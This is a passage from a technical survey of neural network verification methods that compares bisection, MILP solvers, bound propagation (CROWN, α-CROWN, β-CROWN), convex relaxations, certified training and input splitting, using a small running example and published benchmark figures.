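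| Inputs | Hidden layers × ReLUs per layer | Share of weights not zero | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex with bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 99 | 86 |
| 10 | 5 × 10 | 50% | 91 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Neither tool solved any of the networks with five layers of 50 ReLUs and half the weights non-zero. These networks have half as many ReLUs as the controller, but they also have more inputs, more layers, a wider input box and untrained weights, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters most. The share of non-zero weights clearly matters, since reducing it from 50% to 5% increased the number of networks Sherlock solved from 0 to 99.

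Many Reluplex runs ended early with an internal error, and the two tools answer individual queries in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using bisection rather than local search. It does show that Sherlock rarely came near its worst case. The average number of iterations ranged from 2 to 24 across the network types it could solve, although one network needed 407.

The 2018 version provides a better comparison, because it sets Sherlock against a single MILP that maximises the output with the same solver, Gurobi. Both used constants from interval arithmetic. Sherlock's tolerance was 0.05. The largest of the 16 test networks are chains that link a controller to a network model of the system it controls, so that one long network covers several time steps. On one processor core, four of the five largest gave these results:

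| Layers | ReLUs | Sherlock: time | Sherlock: nodes | Single MILP: time | Single MILP: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2,292 | 8 min | 2,300 | 1 h 1 min | 16,000 |
| 19 | 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15,000 | 15 h 1 min | 150,000 |
| 24 | 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | 30,000 | timed out | not given |
| 127 | 6,845 | 3 min 27 s | 1 | timed out | not given |

The deepest network was one of the fastest to solve. The first local search reached the maximum, and the first relaxation was tight enough to certify it.

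Sherlock was faster than the single MILP on all six networks with more than 1,000 ReLUs and slower on the smaller ones, where neither method took long. With 23 cores, Sherlock used less processor time on 15 of the 16 networks but explored fewer nodes on only seven. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to parallel search, in which some processors explore cases that turn out to be unnecessary.

They attribute Sherlock's advantage to local search, which supplies good incumbents that let the solver prune more cases. This can only be part of the reason. Even with a perfect incumbent, the solver must still examine every case whose relaxed maximum exceeds the true maximum. Sherlock's tolerance eliminates some of these, because the solver can discard any case that cannot beat the current value by 0.05. If the single MILP had to reach Gurobi's much smaller default gap, some of the saving came from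 accepting a less precise answer.

Sherlock's 2018 version also avoids some of the repeated work in bisection. According to Dutta and colleagues, Gurobi can keep its search tree between thresholds. The procedure then resembles a single maximisation that pauses occasionally to let local search improve the best solution found so far.

### Bisection compared with a built-in objective

Strong and colleagues tested whether a verifier finds a maximum faster by answering repeated yes-or-no queries or by optimising an objective directly. They used two versions of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. MarabouBin treats the verifier as a black box and bisects the interval containing the maximum until it is narrower than 0.0001. MarabouOpt adds the objective to the verifier's own search and keeps the best output found so far. They compared both with MIPVerify, the MILP tool by Tjeng and colleagues. Every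 run had one processor, 8 GB of memory and a two-hour limit.

In two of their four test sets, the task is to maximise an output. In the ACAS Xu set, the solver maximises the difference between two advisory scores, on each of 45 networks and four input regions. In the TinyTaxiNet set, small networks with 32, 64 or 128 ReLUs estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a 16-by-8-pixel image, and the solver maximises the estimated distance from the centre line over all small changes to an image. In the other two sets, the solver searches for the smallest input change that produces a wrong answer.

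| Test set | Problems | MarabouBin | MarabouOpt | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, largest output | 180 | 82 solved, mean 1,310 s | 97 solved, mean 638 s | 90 solved, mean 13 s |
| TinyTaxiNet, largest output | 180 | 120 solved, mean 169 s | 126 solved, mean 49 s | 180 solved, mean 18 s |
| ACAS Xu, smallest change | 225 | 123 solved, mean 4,103 s | 174 solved, mean 1,301 s | 138 solved, mean 2,178 s |
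| Digits, smallest change | 200 | 29 solved, mean 1,838 s | 14 solved, mean 944 s | 61 solved, mean 1,625 s |

The means cover only the problems that each tool solved, so they aren't directly comparable. But on both output sets, MarabouOpt, which uses the same underlying verifier with a built-in objective, solved more problems than MarabouBin in less total time. Even starting from a bracket of width 1, MarabouBin would need 14 queries to reach its tolerance, and many of these repeat the same cases with a slightly different threshold.

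Repeated threshold queries can take more computation than maximising the output directly. A single query is often quick when its threshold is far from the maximum, but bisection loses this advantage because it moves the thresholds towards the maximum.

MarabouBin did better than MarabouOpt on the digit problems, which surprised Strong and colleagues. This may be partly because, when the unknown is the size of an input change, a query about a smaller change covers a smaller set of inputs. More ReLUs may then be stable, and the search may never have to examine the largest set. In a search for an output threshold, by contrast, every query covers the same inputs.

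Neither MarabouOpt nor MIPVerify was best on every problem set. MIPVerify solved all 180 TinyTaxiNet problems. On the ACAS Xu maximisations it was fast when it succeeded, averaging 13 seconds, but MarabouOpt solved seven more, including harder ones on which MIPVerify timed out. Together, the three tools solved 522 of the 785 problems across the four sets. Of these, MIPVerify alone solved 86, MarabouOpt alone solved 36, and MarabouBin, which uses bisection, alone solved three. A user with spare processors could therefore run MIPVerify and MarabouOpt in parallel and lose almost nothing by leaving out MarabouBin.

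These counts describe an early version of Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers have since replaced the Reluplex procedure with a new default, which adds up how far the trial values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that total to zero. Marabou now computes new bounds across the whole network at every step of the search, and one stage of its preparation runs about 60 times faster. It can also pass a prepared problem to Gurobi, because the developers noticed that Gurobi and their own search do well on different problems. The faster verifier would shorten each query, but a bisection that starts every query from scratch would still repeat work.

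### Reusing work between queries

Elsaleh and colleagues reduce this repetition by saving what they call conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur together in any answer to the query. Suppose the solver is testing whether the example network can reach 0.5. If the first two ReLUs are both off, y = −2·ReLU(x₁), and if both are on, y = 2x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁). Neither expression is ever positive, so both combinations are conflicts, and any input that reaches 0.5 must turn on exactly one of the two ReLUs.

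The solver may reuse a conflict from one query in a second query about the same network if the second is at least as strict. Elsaleh and colleagues define this to mean that the second query's input set lies within the first's input set, and its set of outputs that count as a yes lies within the first's set of such outputs. Reuse is sound because any input that satisfied the second query with the conflict's forbidden combination of ReLU states would also satisfy the first query with that combination, and the first search has ruled this out.

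A SAT solver, a program for logic formulas like those in the 3-SAT problem, works with Marabou to apply the saved conflicts. At each node, the verifier passes the current ReLU states to the SAT solver. If they contain a known conflict, the verifier discards the case. If all but one of a conflict's states are present, the remaining ReLU must be in the opposite state to the one in the conflict. In the example, a later query about 0.9 could turn the second ReLU off as soon as it had turned the first one on.

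The saved conflicts moderately sped up two tasks. The first was to find, to within 0.001, the largest safe input change around each of 1,000 digit images. The mean time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds (a 1.35× speed-up), and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185. In the second task, the verifier split the input region in half whenever a query timed out. Across 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the mean time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds (1.92×).

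The order of the queries probably explains much of the difference. A query about half of a split region is stricter than the query about the whole, so the verifier can reuse every conflict it found for the whole. In the search over input changes, it can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries about larger changes. When the verifier proves a change of one size safe, the next query covers a larger change, so it cannot reuse the conflicts from that proof.

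Output thresholds have the same restriction, though Elsaleh and colleagues did not test a search of this kind. "Can y reach 1.5?" is stricter than "can y reach 1.25?", so conflicts carry over from lower thresholds to higher ones. In the example bisection, each threshold from the third query on is lower than the one before, so the solver cannot reuse the conflicts from its earlier refutations. The first query did have a lower threshold, but it ended at its first node and left no conflicts to reuse. Sherlock's thresholds always rise, so each of its queries could use all the conflicts from earlier ones.

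The solver can also save the cases it divided the problem into. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) stores the final cases of one search and starts the next, similar query from them. These cases cover all the inputs whatever the threshold, so the queries can come in any order, but the solver has to check each case again. In the example, the query about 1.25 would start from the two halves left by the query about 1.5 and take six nodes instead of seven. The last five queries would each start from the four final cases and take four nodes. The whole bisection would take 30 nodes instead of 46. That is still well above the seven nodes for a single maximisation, which also keeps each case's numerical bound.

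Some MILP solvers can also keep those bounds between runs. Bosman and colleagues used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that saves its search tree along with a formula for the bound on each case. If only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change, the formula gives a valid bound for the new problem without solving another linear program. Changing the size of the allowed input change alters only these constants. Changing t in the constraint y ≥ t does too, which suggests that the method would also suit bisection over output thresholds.

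In their tests, the time savings were largest when the solver refuted both the earlier query and the new one. On the three digit classifiers, the mean time for such pairs fell from 538 to 16 seconds, from 730 to 83 and from 503 to 21. Restarting from a refuted query also let the solver finish 170 queries that had exceeded the one-hour limit. A bisection that descends towards the maximum consists mostly of refutations; in the example, seven of the eight answers are no.

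When both queries had a counterexample, restarting slowed down 116 of 120 pairs and raised the mean time from 142 to 731 seconds. The savings may also be smaller in a stronger solver, because SYMPHONY is slow to begin with and Bosman and colleagues did not use the tighter bounds of leading verifiers. Their conversion program sets a big-M constant to 100 whenever the input file gives no upper limit for a variable. If the variable could exceed 100, the solver might wrongly report a refutation.

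## Fast outer bounds from relaxed versions of the network

A relaxation can give an outer bound on the output range without any search, though the bound may be too wide. The exact range in the running example is [0, 1]. The method that needs the least computation gives [−2, 4], and the best method that relaxes each ReLU separately gives [−1, 2].

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic stores two numbers for each unit, a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a unit computes z = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b, and each hᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then z lies within a distance r of a centre c, where

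- c = Σ wᵢ(lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 + b, and
- r = Σ |wᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ)/2.

A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). In the example, the output has c = 1 and r = 3, which gives [−2, 4], the crude bound from the first section.

Each layer needs one multiplication by the weights and one by their absolute values, so the method takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Tjeng and colleagues note that the limits are exact for the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs, because the network's inputs vary independently within a box. Beyond that layer, the method does not track which units share inputs, and the error tends to grow with every layer.

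### Carrying a linear formula back to the inputs

Linear bound propagation keeps more information by bounding each unit with a formula instead of a number. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a widely used version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Another well-known method, DeepPoly, is mathematically identical to CROWN, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023).

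For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the method uses one line below the ReLU and one above it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

To find an upper bound on the output, it works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace every ReLU with a positive weight by its upper line, and every ReLU with a negative weight by its lower line.
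3. Rewrite the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Maximise this linear formula over the box by setting each input to one of its two limits.

In the example, the upper lines for the first two ReLUs are 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2, as in the solver's first relaxation. The third ReLU has a negative weight, so its lower line αx₁ applies. Together they give

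y ≤ 2 + x₁ − 2αx₁ = 2 + (1 − 2α)x₁.

The x₂ terms have cancelled, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The bound is 2 + x₁ with α = 0 and 2 − x₁ with α = 1. Both reach 3 somewhere in the box.

For the minimum, the first two ReLUs use their lower lines, with slopes α₁ and α₂, and the third uses its upper line. The result is

y ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ − 1.

If each slope is either 0 or 1, the smallest value on the box is −2 in all four combinations. Propagation with these fixed slopes therefore gives [−2, 3].

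Zhang and colleagues set the slope of the lower line to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example every range is symmetric, so all slopes leave the same area and the rule picks 1 only because of how it breaks ties. The area measures the error at one ReLU, not how the errors combine at the output. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, which is ½ for every ReLU here. It would get the better result of [−1, 2]. But on the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, their rule certified input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did.

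The lines depend on l and u, so the method must first bound the input of every hidden ReLU, with a backward pass for each. For m layers of n units, the total computation grows as m²n³. In 2018, a network with more than 10,000 units took about a minute on one processor core. The same procedure works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, with tangents and chords as the bounding lines, but took about 20% longer.

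### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a program can adjust the slopes to tighten the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with gradient descent, a method now called α-CROWN.

In the example, x₁ ranges from −1 to 1, so the largest value of 2 + (1 − 2α)x₁ is 2 + |1 − 2α|.

| Slope α | Bound as a formula | Largest value on the box |
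|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − x₁ | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 − 0.6x₁ | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 2 − 0.2x₁ | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 + x₁ | 3 |

At α = ½ the formula no longer depends on the input, and the upper bound is 2. Setting α₁ = α₂ = ½ in the formula for the minimum gives a lower bound of −1. Optimising the slopes therefore narrows the range from [−2, 3] to [−1, 2]. A user can stop the optimisation at any point, because every row of the table gives a valid upper bound.

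Like running or training the network, the calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so it suits graphics processors. The software that computes gradients during training can also compute how the bound changes with each slope. Xu and colleagues estimate that bounding a network this way on a graphics processor can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that linear-program solvers are hard to run in parallel on such hardware.

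### The triangle relaxation

The linear program in question comes from the mixed-integer encoding, once the 0-or-1 variable b may take any value between 0 and 1. Two of the encoding's inequalities limit the ReLU's output h from above: h ≤ u·b and h ≤ z − l·(1 − b). The first means that b is at least h/u. Since l is negative, a larger b makes the second inequality stricter, so h is largest when b is exactly h/u. Substituting this value gives h ≤ z − l + l·h/u, which rearranges to

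h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper line from CROWN. The other two inequalities, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, stay as they are. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. A solver can then find the output's maximum and minimum by linear programming. In the example this gives [−1, 2], the same range as at the first node of the search tree.

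Optimised slopes gave the same range as the linear program, even though propagation uses only one lower line and the triangle has two lower edges. Any lower line αz is a weighted average of the two edges, with weight 1 − α on h ≥ 0 and weight α on h ≥ z. The linear program can use whichever edge is higher at each point, so its upper bound at a given x₁ is 2 − |x₁|. Propagation must use one α for the whole box, but the best choice, ½, gives a flat upper bound of 2, which equals the peak of 2 − |x₁|. By linear programming duality, the best slopes always give the linear program's bound if both methods use the same limits for every ReLU input. Gradient descent may stop short of the best slopes, leaving the propagated bound slightly looser.

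Xu and colleagues found that optimised propagation can also give tighter bounds than the linear program, because it tightens the limits on hidden units as it runs. Suppose the example's output y feeds another ReLU, v = ReLU(y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 1, v is always 0.

- With slopes of 0 or 1, y appears to range over [−2, 3], so the new ReLU's input appears to range over [−4.5, 0.5]. A linear program built on these limits knows that y is at most 2, but it still allows v to reach 0.4.
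- With optimised slopes, propagation proves that y is at most 2 before it relaxes the new ReLU. That ReLU's input is therefore at most −0.5, the unit is stable, and v is 0.

The linear program would also give 0 if it started from the better limits. It cannot improve the limits while it runs, because treating l and u as variables would make the constraints non-linear. Solving additional linear programs for the hidden ReLUs, as Plate and colleagues did, could supply the better limits, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network.

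### Which connections between units each method loses

All these methods err by allowing combinations of values that no input produces, but they lose different connections between units.

| Method | What it keeps for each unstable ReLU | Connection lost in the example | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | two numbers | the ReLUs share the inputs x₁ and x₂ | [−2, 4] |
| propagation, slopes 0 or 1 | one line above and one below | the lower line is loose on one side of zero, and the errors add up | [−2, 3] |
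| propagation, optimised slopes | the same, with the best lower line | each ReLU can deviate from its true value independently | [−1, 2] |
| triangle linear program | one line above and two below | each ReLU can deviate from its true value independently | [−1, 2] |

For example, at the centre of the box, the triangle relaxation lets the first two ReLUs each output 1 instead of 0, because it does not constrain their errors jointly.

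### The limit of relaxing ReLUs one at a time

As Tjeng and colleagues pointed out, no linear relaxation that uses only a ReLU's own input range can be tighter than the triangle. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to the existing fast verifiers based on linear relaxations. It put them into one framework and proved that none can give tighter bounds than the linear program with the tightest relaxation of each layer. Solving the dual problem instead, another common approach, doesn't get past this limit either.

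They then tested whether existing methods were close to this limit. They solved the linear programs for every hidden unit of several networks on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The resulting bounds were only modestly tighter than those of a fast propagation method, so most of the looseness came from the relaxation.

Rewriting the network cannot always remove this error. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The usual network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). On the box [0, 1]², the ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so at x = y = 1 the triangle allows an output of ½, and the upper bound is 1.5 instead of 1. The result is surprising because max never decreases in either input, so its exact maximum on any box is its value at the upper corner.

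A relaxation can get past the limit while still treating one ReLU at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a stronger relaxation than the triangle, which Baader and colleagues describe as considering several of a unit's inputs jointly. In the running example, even the tightest relaxation of this kind leaves the upper bound at 2, for the reason given in the section on solvers.

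### Relaxing several ReLUs together

A joint relaxation of the first two ReLUs removes this error. Their inputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each can be as large as 2, but not at the same time: the possible pairs fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum of the two ReLUs is 2 at the first two corners, where x₁ = 1, and 0 at the other two, where x₁ = −1. Because the sum is a convex function, it cannot rise above the plane through its corner values, so

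ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 + x₁.

The separate upper lines gave only y ≤ 2 + x₁. With the new constraint, y is at most 1 + x₁ − 2·max(0, x₁) = 1 − |x₁|, so the upper bound is exactly 1.

The diamond shape is essential. A method that relaxes the two ReLUs together but lets their inputs range over the whole square [−2, 2]² gets 2 + x₁ again, because the square includes the corner (2, 2). The exact lower bound needs a constraint on all three ReLUs. The inputs of the first two sum to 2x₁, and two ReLUs together output at least as much as one ReLU applied to the sum of their inputs, so the first two output at least ReLU(2x₁) = 2·ReLU(x₁) in total. This gives y ≥ 0. With both constraints, the linear program gives the exact range, [0, 1].

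For any network with one hidden layer, the tightest joint relaxation of the whole layer gives the exact output range. But finding all the constraints in that relaxation is as hard as the original problem, so practical tools jointly relax only small groups of neurons.

With more layers, even an ideal joint relaxation of each layer can fail. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first layer has two ReLUs, with outputs

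- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), and
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex relaxation must also allow their midpoint, (1, 1), where the final output is 0. But no input produces (1, 1), and the true minimum is 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't eliminate it.

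Joint relaxation still has an advantage over single-ReLU methods. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network for which a joint relaxation of each layer gives exact bounds. This includes max(x, y), although no ReLU network that computes it gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box.

Recent tools are designed to gain the benefit of joint constraints with less computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* computes ordinary bounds first, then adds joint constraints for only a few ReLUs. It selects them with rules that verifiers normally use to decide which ReLU to split, since these rules already identify units with loose relaxations. The final bounds are never looser than the ordinary ones. In tests on digit classifiers, Marabou with this change solved 49% more queries than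 the standard version and took 17% less time.

Tighter limits on the hidden units can also make up for the lack of joint constraints. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) treats each hidden layer in turn as the last and computes tight limits for its units. This takes less work because some ReLUs in the last layer need no 0-or-1 variable, like the third ReLU when a solver maximises the running example. The incomplete version of the SART verifier had a higher success rate than PRIMA, an established tool that relaxes groups of ReLUs, and took 44.6% less time.

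### How loose the bounds are in practice

Tjeng and colleagues compared the fast methods of 2017 and 2018 with exact answers. For each of 100 digit images, they computed the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network choose a particular wrong digit. A fast method can certify a lower limit on this change by proving that the correct digit scores higher than the wrong one for all smaller changes. When the size of a change was measured by the largest change to any one pixel, the best certified limit was less than half the true value, even though the networks were small. The gap widened in deeper networks. These networks had not been trained to be easy to verify.

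Salman and colleagues found a similar gap for ordinary networks on ten digit images. The certified limits were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change that an attack could find. Part of this gap may come from the attack, which can miss smaller changes. They also measured the share of test images on which a small change could cause an error, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs:

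| Training | Largest change per pixel | Proved vulnerable | Not proved robust: MILP, one-hour limit | Not proved robust: triangle linear programs | Not proved robust: fast propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| with proved bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

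In the second row, the true share lies between 16.25% and 34.37%. The linear programs only reduce the estimate from 71.34% to 61.59%, even though they require an enormous amount of computation. In the last row, even the fast method comes within four percentage points of the exact answer.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for changes limited by their total Euclidean length. It measures verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly despite any allowed change. The allowed inputs form a ball around each image, which is a difficult shape for methods that store a separate range for each unit, because separate ranges describe a box. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface,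 or 28 times as far for a digit image with 784 pixels.

The new method keeps the shape that the first layer's weights give to the input set. In the running example, it would keep the diamond of possible ReLU inputs instead of the surrounding square. The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image, without splitting into cases. SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, adds ellipsoids to the ranges. An attack provides the upper limit on verified accuracy.

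| Network | Upper limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, ordinary training | 98% | 3% in 2.3 s | 42% in 8.4 s | 69% in 10.1 s |
| digits, adversarial training | 98.5% | 0% in 2.5 s | 33% in 7.8 s | 90.5% in 4.4 s |
| small colour photos, ordinary training | 75.5% | 5% in 2.3 s | 34.5% in 7.4 s | 51.5% in 21.1 s |
| small colour photos, adversarial training | 63.5% | 0.5% in 2.5 s | 9% in 8.0 s | 39.5% in 24.6 s |
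| digits, trained to limit sensitivity | 84% | 0% in 8.2 s | 79.5% in 32.7 s | 82.5% in 5.1 s |

The rows allow different amounts of change, so figures are comparable only within a row. The low results for α-CROWN don't apply to output ranges over a box. Chiu and colleagues describe bound propagation as highly effective when each input has its own limits, and attribute its weakness here to the mismatch between balls and boxes. Still, the first four rows show that a bound computed in a few seconds can be so loose that it proves almost nothing.

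### Training networks for tight bounds

How tight a bound is depends on the weights as well as on the function the network computes. The running example computes max(0, |x₂| − |x₁|). Another network for the same function first computes the two absolute values with four ReLUs, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and then applies a fifth ReLU to their difference:

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)).

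Each of the four inner ReLUs outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the outer ReLU's input lies in [−2, 2] and interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 2]. This is narrower than the triangle relaxation's result for the original network. Propagation with optimised slopes now gives exactly [0, 1], because the upper lines for ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) are (x₂ + 1)/2 and (1 − x₂)/2, which sum to 1.

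Training can produce a network with tight bounds. Certified training computes an outer bound on the worst error over a small region around each training example, then adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The bound can fall either because the network becomes more robust or because it becomes easier to bound.

Having fewer unstable ReLUs can make a network easier to bound. Suppose training lowers the constant in the original example's first ReLU from 0 to −2. Its input, x₁ + x₂ − 2, is now never positive, so the ReLU is always off. The interval upper bound on y falls from 4 to 2, while the true maximum stays at 1, so the overshoot shrinks from 3 to 1. But the network now outputs 0 at (0, 1) instead of 1. If the original output was correct, the change that tightened the bound also made the network less accurate.

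The two digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared, each with 4,804 ReLUs, show the same pattern. The one trained with proved bounds had far fewer unstable ReLUs than the one trained on adversarial examples, and more that were always off, an average of 3,130 per image compared with 875. The network trained with proved bounds also misclassified more unmodified test images, 1.89% compared with 0.96%.

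Training a network to be less sensitive to its input also makes it easier to bound. The last network in Chiu and colleagues' table was trained to keep its Lipschitz constant small. This constant is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, and multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a crude upper bound on it. That calculation alone verified 77% of the images in one second, close to the upper limit of 84%. It verified none for the five networks without such training.

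The loosest bounds work best during training. In 2023, Baader and colleagues reported that all the leading certified training methods relied on interval arithmetic, even though tighter relaxations were available. They cite earlier research that attributes this to how hard the tighter bounds are to minimise, since those bounds can jump or react too strongly when the weights change slightly. However, interval bounds severely restrict the network and reduce its accuracy.

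This loss of accuracy grows with the region that the bounds have to cover. In Salman and colleagues' tests, networks trained with proved bounds misclassified 4.09% of unmodified digits when the training allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, 15.72% at 0.2, and 67.97% at 0.4.

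## Tightening outer bounds a step at a time

A fast outer bound is often too loose to be useful, but a program can tighten it by dividing the problem into pieces and bounding each piece separately. The outer bound for the whole problem then runs from the lowest of the pieces' lower limits to the highest of their upper limits. This bound is valid at every stage of the division, so the user can stop at any time. Two other approaches tighten the bound without dividing the problem. One treats a few chosen ReLUs exactly and relaxes the rest, and the other replaces the network with a smaller one.

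### Splitting the input box

The simplest pieces are smaller boxes. Suppose a program cuts the running example's box into four quarter-squares and applies interval arithmetic to each. On the two squares with x₁ ≤ 0 it gets [0, 1], which is exact because only one of the three ReLUs can be on in each square. On the two squares with x₁ ≥ 0 it gets [−2, 3]. In the upper one, the limit of 3 comes from combining x₁ + x₂ = 2, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, which no single input satisfies. The outer bound for the whole box is therefore [−2, 3], hardly better than the [−2, 4] obtained without splitting.

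Smaller squares tighten the outer bound. Once their side s is ½ or less, the bound is [−3s, 1 + s], so the error shrinks in proportion to s. To bring the upper end within 0.01 of the true maximum, the squares need a side of 1/128, which means 65,536 squares in a uniform grid.

Branch and bound avoids most of this work by splitting only the squares where the output could still exceed the highest value found so far. If the program has already found that the output at (0, 1) is 1, it can drop both left-hand squares after the first split. Once the squares have sides of ¼ or less, only two at each size have an upper limit above 1, one touching (0, 1) and the other touching (0, −1). The program reaches the same precision after bounding 85 boxes.

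The number of inputs limits this approach. Halving every input's interval once makes 4 boxes with two inputs and 32 with five. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, the number of boxes has 237 digits. Branch and bound discards many boxes, but it may have to split along a large share of the inputs before the bounds improve much. Network size matters less directly, because each box needs only one quick pass through the network.

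### ZoPE, an optimiser for networks with few inputs

*ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) combines input splitting with a better bound for each box. It encloses the possible values in a zonotope, a shape described by a centre plus fixed multiples of several numbers, each between −1 and 1. The two inputs of the running example are already numbers of this kind, and each unstable ReLU adds one more to represent its error.

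If a ReLU's input z ranges over [−2, 2], for example, its output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. It can therefore be written as z/2 + ½ + ½e, with e between −1 and 1. Doing this for all three ReLUs in the example gives

y = ½ + ½e₁ + ½e₂ − ½e₃.

The inputs have cancelled. The largest value is the centre plus the sizes of all the multiples, ½ + 1½ = 2, and the smallest is the centre minus those sizes, ½ − 1½ = −1. This step doesn't require a solver. The table shows how both kinds of bound improve with splitting.

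| Pieces | Interval arithmetic | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| whole box | [−2, 4] | [−1, 2] |
| 2 halves, split on x₁ | [−2, 4] | [−0.67, 1.33] |
| 4 squares | [−2, 3] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 16 squares | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.25, 1] |
| 64 squares | [−0.75, 1.25] | [−0.125, 1] |

At each step, ZoPE takes the box with the most promising bound and halves it along its widest side. It also runs the network at the centre of each box to obtain an incumbent, and it stops when the gap between the bound and the incumbent is small enough. Strong and colleagues tried choosing the test point more carefully but found little benefit, because the looseness of the zonotope usually accounts for more of the gap.

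The reverse happens in the running example. Four squares are enough to prove that y is at most 1, but the output at all four centres is 0. The incumbent then rises to ½, ¾ and so on as the squares shrink. Reaching ZoPE's usual gap of 0.0001 would take about 15 halvings of each input's range, while testing the corner (0, 1) would close the gap at once.

In the 2021 tests, ZoPE checked the first ACAS Xu property about 25 times as fast as the best of three established verifiers. That property concerns only the upper end of one output's range. ZoPE was only competitive on the second, third and fourth properties. These compare several scores, so ZoPE sometimes has to solve a linear program for a box instead of using the formula for a single output. Every tool was limited to one processor core, which may have put those designed for parallel search at a disadvantage.

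In a second test, the network generated camera images of a taxiway and fed them to a controller, and the task was to maximise the control effort. ZoPE solved 25 of these problems in 13.5 seconds. The alternative, dividing part of the input box into a fixed grid and solving a MILP for each cell, took 3,728 seconds with a 3 × 3 grid, 1,171 with 5 × 5 and 2,473 with 15 × 15. The time fell and then rose because a finer grid makes each MILP easier to solve but requires more of them.

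The controller in that test reads 128-pixel images, which have too many inputs to split. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for other variation, and these determine the whole image. Users who can describe the realistic images with a few numbers may be able to apply input splitting to their own image networks in the same way. The resulting range covers only images that the generator can produce.

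### Splitting on ReLU signs without linear programs

For networks with many inputs, splitting on whether a ReLU is on or off usually makes more sense. The solver in the earlier search tree did this and solved a linear program for each case. Fast bound propagation takes much less computation, but its basic form cannot use the condition that defines a case. The β-CROWN method of Wang and colleagues adds that condition with a multiplier.

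Take the case x₁ ≥ 0 in the running example. The third ReLU is on, so the upper lines for the other two give y ≤ 2 − x₁. Ordinary propagation maximises this formula over the whole box and gets 3, at x₁ = −1, which lies outside the case. β-CROWN adds the term βx₁, where β can be any number that is zero or positive:

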